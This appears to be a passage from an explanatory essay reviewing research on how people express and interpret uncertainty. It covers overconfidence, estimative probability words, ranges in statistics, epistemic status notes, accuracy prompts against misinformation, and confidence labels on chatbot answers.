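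Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the way researchers measured confidence had produced this result. Someone who sees eight boxes to fill in may put a few per cent in each, even in those they think impossible. The range researchers calculate from the boxes then looks wide, although the person is as sure as ever. In two of their experiments, more than 60% of the people who first ticked the outcomes they thought possible then gave some probability to outcomes they hadn't ticked.

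They therefore ran ten experiments in which participants predicted sports results or other people's preferences. Everyone rated their confidence in the same way, whether or not they had filled in the boxes. In one experiment, American football fans predicted a team's score and on average gave themselves about a 60% chance of being within five points, but they were that close 38% of the time. Filling in the boxes raised their confidence by about four percentage points compared with doing nothing, and in two later experiments on basketball it raised confidence by about five. In other experiments the exercise had no clear effect, but it never reliably lowered confidence.

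Hu and Simmons think the exercise reassures people. Most participants put most of their probability close to their original guess and very little on anything else, so considering every outcome may have persuaded them that the alternatives were unlikely. The exercise also didn't help them tell good predictions from bad ones, since the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy hardly changed.

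### Words, numbers and ranges

A speaker who has judged the evidence well still has to convey how sure they are, and words such as "likely" do this poorly. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled an official estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". He had asked the colleagues who approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

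Some organisations try to keep certainty in line with evidence by defining the words they use for probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of how people in 24 countries understood these phrases. Readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the researchers put the numbers next to the words, so that readers didn't have to remember the scale, readers came closer to the intended meanings and distinguished better between phrases.

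Many experts worry that people will trust them less if they admit to being unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments and one on the BBC News website that tested whether this happens. In the first experiment, some people read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

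On a seven-point scale, people's trust in the figure averaged 4.5 when they saw it alone, 4.3 when they saw the range and 3.5 when they read the vague sentence. Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and made no clear difference to trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on the unemployment rate, and those who saw a range trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as the others did.

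A small loss of trust in the figure is reasonable, since readers have learned that it is less exact than it looked. The vague sentence may do more damage because readers have to guess how large the error could be. But even readers who saw a range noticed that the figure was uncertain without grasping how uncertain it was. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, readers did not judge the figure to be clearly more or less certain. Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, probably because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

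Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same when they gave 10,519 people in 12 countries an estimate of the share of older people with COVID-19 who needed hospital care. A wide range, from 10% to 34% around an estimate of 17%, barely reduced trust in the figure and did not reduce trust in its source. But Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants in several studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as the opposite.

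These experiments support giving a range with an official statistic, but they measured trust right after a single reading. People also have to include the range when they repeat the statistic to others, and Graeber's retellers tended to leave such information out, though less often when reminded.

### "Epistemic status" notes

Writers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum often begin a post with a note on its "epistemic status", such as "a guess after an afternoon's reading" or "confident, and I work in this field". Readers learn how sure the writer is before they read the argument. A good note also shows how much evidence the writer has, which a probability alone does not.

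Some forum users complain that people later cite these posts as if they were more certain than the notes indicated. They suspect that readers remember a claim but forget where it came from or how doubtful it was. One of them was confident of having seen this happen but couldn't remember which posts were involved. Another user replied that a note might change how readers first understand a post, so that they remember it as an idea to explore even after forgetting the note. A popular post may also deserve more confidence than its author first had in it if many critics have read it and found no serious mistake.

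No trial seems to have tested whether epistemic status notes work. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which psychologists warned people that some of what they were about to read might be false. A detailed warning reduced people's reliance on information that was later withdrawn but did not eliminate it, and a general warning reduced it less. Those warnings concerned claims that turned out to be false, whereas most epistemic status notes concern unsettled claims. To test the notes directly, researchers could show readers the same post with or without a note, then ask them weeks later to summarise it and say how sure they are of its conclusion.

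### Reminders to think about accuracy

Inattention seems to explain much of the sharing of false news, so researchers have tried reminding people to think about accuracy. In a survey, having people judge the accuracy of each headline before deciding whether to share it halved the sharing of false ones. Real platforms don't require this step, and reminders have much smaller effects there.

Pennycook and Rand combined 20 of their group's own experiments, with 26,863 participants, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes the overall effect in such an analysis as small and not present in every experiment. Several accuracy prompts in quick succession seemed to work better than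 one.

The largest trials used advertisements on social media. Lin, Garro and colleagues, in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, showed Facebook users reminders about accuracy in a trial with about 33 million people. Among users who had shared misinformation the week before, the reminder made them 2.6% less likely to share any in the following hour. On Twitter, where users saw three reminders a day for more than a week, the reduction was between 3.7% and 6.3%. A platform could cheaply show such reminders to millions of people, but most of those who would have shared misinformation still did.

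Results also vary from place to place. *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* reports a trial on Facebook Messenger in which reminders reduced the sharing of misinformation by 2.3 percentage points, or 4.9%. Warning flags and links to related articles had no effect. In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, each participant saw ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. According to the psychologists' statement, reminders improved people's choices in some countries, but not in those where people were more inclined to believe misinformation.

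That pattern makes sense if reminders mainly help people who would recognise a false claim if they stopped to think. Someone who is certain that a false story is true can consider its accuracy and share it anyway. In *Trust issues*, a study of adolescents, a reminder did not change which online sources participants trusted, but it made older participants less likely to share inaccurate websites and more likely to share accurate ones.

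Another approach is to show people what others think of a post. *The Misleading count* tested putting the number of users who had called a post misleading next to its number of likes. This reduced people's willingness to share misinformation by 0.20 standard deviations, and in a British experiment it worked better than an accuracy reminder. But the count could mislead people about a true post if enough users call it misleading because they dislike what it says.

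### Reliability labels on chatbot answers

A chatbot could state how reliable each answer is, so that users don't have to judge by its fluent tone. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI regularly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw no indication of reliability, and others saw source icons, a confidence rating in words or numbers, or sources with a comment on how far they agreed.

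People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The same people gave right answers an average of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence labels influenced them about as much as the truth did. The researchers assigned high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the labels carried no information about accuracy. The experiment therefore can't show how much well-calibrated labels would help, but it does show that people give some weight to confidence labels even when they are uninformative.

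When the researchers then told people whether the answer was right, the differences between the types of indicator disappeared. But when the answer was wrong, trust fell further if the confidence rating had been high than if it had been low. This resembles what happened to imaginary witnesses who were sure of something false. Some of the larger fall may just have cancelled the extra trust that the high rating had produced a minute earlier. Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should err on the side of low ratings, since following bad advice usually does more harm than ignoring good advice. But a chatbot that hedged everything would not help users decide which answers to check.

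Percentages alone don't solve the problem, because people disagree about what they measure. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some thought a figure such as 85% was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. The experiment itself asked people only for their impressions of a single screenshot, with nothing at stake, so it doesn't show how they would use such ratings over months.

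### When people start to doubt true claims

Critics of general warnings object that the warnings make people distrust true claims as well as false ones. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 news stories, of which 950 are true, and believes 760 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. If a warning makes the reader reject a tenth of each group they would have believed, they will reject 76 true stories and two false ones, and the share of their beliefs that is true will not change.

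Some remedies make people warier of true claims as well as false ones. In one trial, researchers appealed to people's ability to help stop misinformation, and participants became less willing to share both false and true posts. In *Good news or bad news?*, researchers warned high-school students that positive stories were more likely to be false. The students became much less willing to share false stories and slightly less willing to share true ones. The researchers consider this trade-off acceptable. Whether it is depends on how many true stories the students normally see, and on whether good news really is less reliable outside the experiment. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a chatbot's answers made people rely less on wrong answers but reject more right ones.

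Adding doubt can mislead readers even without a warning. In an experiment with 320 students, those who read an article presenting both sides of the supposed link between vaccines and autism became less certain that vaccines are safe. Because the evidence is not evenly balanced, the more modest-sounding article gave readers a less accurate picture.

Accuracy reminders have a better record on this point than general appeals. In one set of survey experiments, several kinds of reminder made people less willing to share false headlines but no less willing to share true ones. Most such experiments show people far more false news than they would normally see. In a simulated social media feed, however, a reminder about accuracy and social norms also improved people's choices when only a fifth or an eighth of the posts were false. The advertising trials are less informative here, because a fall in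 the sharing of misinformation doesn't show whether people also shared fewer true stories.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* reports that paying people to be accurate made them better at telling true headlines from false ones, mainly because they accepted more true stories that didn't suit their politics. They had been too doubtful of those stories, so a warning to be less sure of what they read could not have helped in this way and could have made the problem worse.

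Warren and colleagues describe research in which people who checked the sources behind a chatbot's answers got better at deciding when to rely on it, though they still relied on some wrong answers. Many people don't open a source when given only a link, but showing the relevant evidence alongside the answer seems to make them more likely to look at it.
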